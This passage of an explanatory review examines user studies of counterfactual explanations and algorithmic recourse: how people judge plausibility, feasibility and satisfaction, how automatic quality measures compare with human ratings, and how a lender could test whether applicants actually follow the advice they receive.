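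Closeness to the data best matches the idea that a plausible case is a likely one. But a player who has never heard of these aliens doesn't know which diets are likely. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that such players judge plausibility by similarity instead, which would make the closest counterfactuals more plausible to them. They also raise the possibility that larger changes were harder to take in. They did not ask the players how plausible the counterfactuals were, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

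*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* notes, however, that psychologists tend to explain plausibility more by people's knowledge of a subject than by similarity. On that account, the game left people without the knowledge they normally use to judge whether a case is realistic.

How Kuhl and colleagues generated their data further limits the result. They started with every possible combination of leaves and trained the decision tree on a random sample of at most a third of them, so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Because combinations were left out by chance, they were no less realistic than those in the sample. Restricting the counterfactuals to the sample therefore made the changes larger without making them more realistic. The experiment is fair evidence that unnecessarily large changes make learning harder, but it could not show whether realism helps.

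Gaps in a bank's data have better reasons than gaps in the game's data. If nobody with an income of £30,000 has savings of £20,000, that is probably because it is hard to save so much on that income. An applicant will know this from her own life and might dismiss a counterfactual that ignores it. The game also made every change achievable, since a player could pick any number of leaves and changing one plant had no effect on the others. Kuhl and colleagues point out that real decisions are rarely like this. Their result is therefore not evidence about how much feasibility matters.

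### The changes people make themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce counterfactuals instead of judging them. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and the same 50 misclassified MNIST digits they used to test the automatic methods. The tool showed the network's answer and the correct one for each image, and the students' task was to edit the image so that the network would label it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest changes they could.

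The students changed the images much more than Wachter and colleagues' method, CEM or the prototype method did. Only REVISE, which redraws the whole image, changed them as much. Students told to make small changes altered the images less than the other students did, but still more than the methods that look for small changes. The students' images also belonged more clearly to the correct class. The network gave that class an average probability of 0.94 for the students' images and at most 0.66 for any of the methods.

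In a pilot study with 30 quick sketches and only five participants, people tended to add whole parts to the sketches. For example, when the network had classified a helicopter as a mushroom, they drew rotor blades on it. The automatic methods either changed a few pixels that nobody would notice or found no counterfactual.

Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' versions of each digit into one image before comparing the students with the methods. An average of 42 drawings may look more typical than any single one, which could explain part of the resemblance to the correct class. But averaging can't explain the size of the changes, because an average image is never further from the original than the separate drawings are on average.

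Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the class, but the students' task gave them other reasons to make large edits. They could not see the network's decision boundary and were not told whether an edit had worked, so it made sense to change more than the minimum. The target class was also the image's true class, so they only had to turn a badly written five into a better one. A counterfactual for a loan applicant usually has to describe a different financial situation, not a clearer version of the present one. The task also did not require the students to learn anything from the finished images.

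The results of this study and the alien game are compatible, because they tested different people on different material. A player of the game can see at once that a counterfactual has three leaves where she chose two, but she has no idea what a normal diet looks like. A small change to an image may be invisible, but everyone knows what a five looks like. The loan applicant can read a change of £1,000 as easily as the player reads a change of one leaf, and she also knows roughly what people in her position earn and save. Neither study shows whether a small change or a typical result would matter more to her.

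According to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Förster and colleagues varied the number of features changed in explanations of tabular data and found that people rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one. In the loan example, this would favour the counterfactual with an income of 35 and savings of 6.25 over the closest one, which changes only savings.

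### What goes with satisfaction

The largest set of human ratings comes from Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They wrote 30 short scenarios, based on the output of counterfactual methods for datasets such as Adult, and altered some to cover a wide range of quality. One tells a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Others recommend impossible changes, such as a different age. The 206 participants rated every scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and the researchers excluded 10 participants for careless answers.

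In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used linear regression on the remaining 5,880 sets of ratings to predict satisfaction from the other seven qualities. A coefficient shows how much predicted satisfaction rises when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same. R² is the share of the variation in satisfaction that the model accounts for. The last column comes from a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying influences that could account for all seven ratings. A number near 1 means that the rating largely follows the main influence.

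| Rating | Coefficient, all seven ratings | Coefficient, without feasibility and trust | Link to the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.362 | – | 0.79 |
| Feasibility | 0.358 | – | 0.78 |
| Completeness | 0.170 | 0.413 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.03 |
| Consistency | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.77 |
| Fairness | 0.017 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Understandability | −0.069 | −0.082 | 0.37 |
| R² of the model | 0.757 | 0.580 | |

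Trust here means believing that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. It is unrelated to the automatic trust score, which compares distances to different classes. Feasibility means that the suggested actions are "practical, realistic to implement and actionable". By these definitions, people were most satisfied with advice that they expected to work and thought a person could follow.

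The wording of the questions makes this result less surprising. Participants rated satisfaction by how well a scenario explained "how to reach a different outcome", so they were judging it as advice. People who wanted to know whether a bank had treated them fairly might have valued other qualities. The feasibility question also combined being realistic with being achievable, and the study had no question about whether the altered person could exist. The study therefore supports feasibility in a broad sense, but cannot separate it from plausibility.

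The ratings also overlap a great deal. Without feasibility and trust, the model still accounts for 58% of the variation, and the coefficient for consistency rises from 0.067 to 0.322. Consistency can replace the missing ratings because people who rated a scenario as feasible usually rated it as consistent too. Domnich and colleagues infer that people form one general impression of an explanation and do not clearly separate its qualities.

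Differences between raters can add to the overlap. If one person gives every scenario 5 on every question and another gives every scenario 2, their pooled feasibility and satisfaction ratings correlate perfectly, even though neither person has distinguished feasible scenarios from infeasible ones. The data do contain generally high and generally low raters. The regression also treats the 5,880 sets as independent, although each person supplied 30 of them, so its small standard errors understate the uncertainty in the coefficients.

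The general impression does not fully explain the link between feasibility and satisfaction. Participants largely agreed about which scenarios were feasible, and a model fitted to 24 scenarios predicted satisfaction with the other six almost as well, with an average R² of 0.72. Researchers could test whether feasibility itself produces satisfaction by having one group rate feasibility and another rate satisfaction, or by showing two versions of a scenario that differ only in whether the person can make the change.

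High ratings can also be misleading. Domnich and colleagues cite work by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations with several causes, even when the added causes were false. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactuals did not improve participants' knowledge compared with no explanation, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

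Leaving out certain features may mislead people too. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* reports an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that avoided sensitive features, such as race and gender, led people to trust a model more than they should. Those explanations were not counterfactuals, but counterfactual methods that never change an immutable attribute could mislead people in the same way. Applicants may be more satisfied with such explanations partly because the omission hides a reason to complain.

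### Automatic measures and human ratings

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether automatic measures predict people's ratings of counterfactuals, because measures that did could replace most user studies. They used 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, all generated with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of them on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

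The five ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality (r = 0.307), and it accounted for just 9% or so of the variation in quality. The correlations for the other six measures, including closeness to the training data, were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The direction of these correlations is uncertain because Liedeker and colleagues do not state whether they reversed the rating scale before calculating them. Participants answered on a scale from 1, "definitely yes", to 4, "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. The average for understandability is 1.87. On a reversed scale, this would mean that most people could not understand the explanations, which seems unlikely, so the averages probably use the original numbers.

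But in their discussion, they interpret high numbers as good. For example, mushroom counterfactuals with more changes had lower numbers, which they took to mean that people preferred fewer changes. If the correlations also use the original numbers, people preferred more changes and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. The relationships are equally strong either way.

The results also varied between datasets. For mushrooms, several measures, including closeness to the data, had moderate to strong negative correlations with ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Opposite correlations can cancel out when researchers pool the data, so the near-zero result for closeness may hide a real connection within one dataset. However, Liedeker and colleagues calculated 126 correlations for the three datasets,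 and about six would be significant by chance if no measure were related to the ratings.

They also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven measures, using five kinds of model. On average, every kind they could fit reliably did worse than guessing the mean rating. One model reached an R² of 0.33 for satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals, but this was the best of 127 combinations, so its success is probably partly luck.

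For this method and these datasets, the results rule out using any of the seven measures as a reliable substitute for asking people. Closeness to the data may still matter to people, though. With 85 counterfactuals, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. People might also reject counterfactuals that are far enough from the data to look absurd, such as a loan applicant aged 140, but the sample may have included few of these because the prototype method tries to keep all its counterfactuals realistic.

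The students' drawings raise a similar doubt. In Delaney and colleagues' experiment, REVISE's images scored 0.32 on the local outlier factor and the students' images scored 0.06, where higher is better. A researcher who relied on this measure alone would have concluded that REVISE's digits were more realistic than the students'.

Predictors trained on human ratings may do better. Domnich and colleagues trained language models on part of their ratings to predict whether other ratings were low, medium or high. The best was right 85% of the time, compared with 63% for a model without this training. The study used GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3, which newer models have long surpassed. A predictor trained this way can reproduce what people think of an explanation, including their mistakes, but its predictions don't show whether the explanation would help them.

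### Willingness to follow advice

Being satisfied with a scenario about a stranger is different from being willing to change one's own life. In 2023, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima's *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* came closer to measuring that willingness, with 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. The participants entered their own education, job and experience, and imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their income. In the scenario, the lender refused every application. Each participant then saw five sets of suggested changes and rated how willing they would be to accept each one and to act on it.

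Tominaga and colleagues drew the suggestions from a pool of 4,057 profiles. For each participant, they chose five people who earned about a third more and listed how each person's other details differed from the participant's. The five were the person who differed in the fewest features, the person closest by total distance, and three people picked at random. Rules excluded impossible changes, such as losing a degree. Every suggestion described a real combination of features, so the experiment varied distance while keeping the counterfactuals close to the data.

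Willingness to accept a suggestion did not correlate with its distance. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest distances and roughly constant beyond them. This is evidence against the assumption that each reduction in distance makes advice more attractive. It also suggests that a method could move a counterfactual further away to make it more realistic without making people much less willing to follow it, except when the original change was very small.

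The distance measure may explain part of this result. Tominaga and colleagues scaled every feature so that its largest possible change counted as 1. Starting to use Facebook therefore added as much distance as going from a high-school education to a doctorate. Because distance had so little to do with effort, it is unsurprising that people ignored most of it. A measure based on how hard each person found each change might have predicted their answers much better.

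People may also treat feasibility as a minimum requirement. Budde and colleagues describe a study in which acceptance of an automated decision rose strongly with how reasonable people found the advice. Acceptance was related to how actionable they found the advice only when they thought it was hard to act on. If that is right, a bank gains much by removing advice that an applicant cannot follow, but little by making achievable advice easier. An action set, which only rules out some changes, would then capture most of what matters to people about feasibility.

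It is hard to know which changes to exclude. Kirfel and Liefgreen tested explanations with features that people can act on, features that can change in other ways, and features that cannot change. According to Delaney and colleagues, the kind of feature affected how people judged the quality and clarity of an explanation. But Kirfel and Liefgreen also found that these categories, though they look clear in a formula, were often hard for people to define.

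In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators were given the details and preferences of 100 invented people based on the Adult data and judged advice from each person's point of view. They found 60% of the suggestions from the paper's own method reasonable, compared with 33% for Ustun and colleagues' method. The other 40% did not seem reasonable to them, even though the paper's method is designed to suggest changes that require little effort from people with different preferences.

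*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire for rating how easily people could act on an explanation, so researchers no longer have to write their own questions to measure perceived feasibility. In two studies, its ratings agreed with the choices of other participants, who compared explanations in pairs. The questionnaire measures whether people think they could act on an explanation, which may differ from whether they can.

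### Ranges instead of exact values

Advice can also be hard to follow because it is too exact. An applicant who is told she needs an income of £35,000 and savings of £6,250 does not learn what would happen with £36,000 and £6,100. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared exact counterfactuals with ranges of values in which every combination gets the desired decision. For this applicant, the ranges might be an income of £35,000 to £40,000 and savings of £6,250 to £8,000.

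They showed mock loan decisions to 252 people and gave each person one kind of explanation, as numbers, sentences or a diagram. The people who saw ranges correctly answered more questions about the lender's decisions, felt they understood the decisions better and were more confident in their answers. The format did not significantly affect understanding, but it did affect how long people took.

Ranges have an advantage in such a test because they contain more information. If a question concerns an application inside the range, the explanation already gives the answer. A real applicant would benefit in the same way, most of all when she can't control a feature precisely, as with savings that depend on next year's rent.

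A range can include unrealistic combinations even if the bank would approve them all. Someone with an income of 35 and savings of 8 falls inside the range above, but nobody in the bank's data who earns 35 has saved more than 7. VanNostrand and colleagues did not test whether people notice or mind such combinations. An applicant might not need the whole range to be realistic, as long as she can reach some part of it.

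### Carrying out the advice

No published study appears to have followed people who received such advice after a real decision and recorded whether they carried it out. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) described tests of recourse on real users as missing from the literature. It explained that such tests would need a realistic situation in which people feel a machine has treated them unfairly in a matter that affects their lives. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) also found that earlier approaches had not properly assessed whether recourse works for real users.

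Stated willingness is a doubtful substitute for actual behaviour. Tominaga and colleagues' participants received 100 yen and had no loan at stake. Someone who says she would get a further degree may change her mind when she sees the fees, and someone who rules out moving house may do it a year later for other reasons. A hypothetical refusal also can't show whether the advice was right about cause and effect.

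A lender could run the missing study with real applicants. It could randomly assign those it refuses to different kinds of advice, such as the closest achievable change or an achievable change that also lies near the data, and contact them again after a year. It would need to record who tried to make the change, who succeeded, what they spent, and whether the model in use by then approved them. It could also record who repaid their loans. The lender should give every group the actual reasons for the refusal and exclude any advice it already expects to fail, since applicants would be risking their own time and money.
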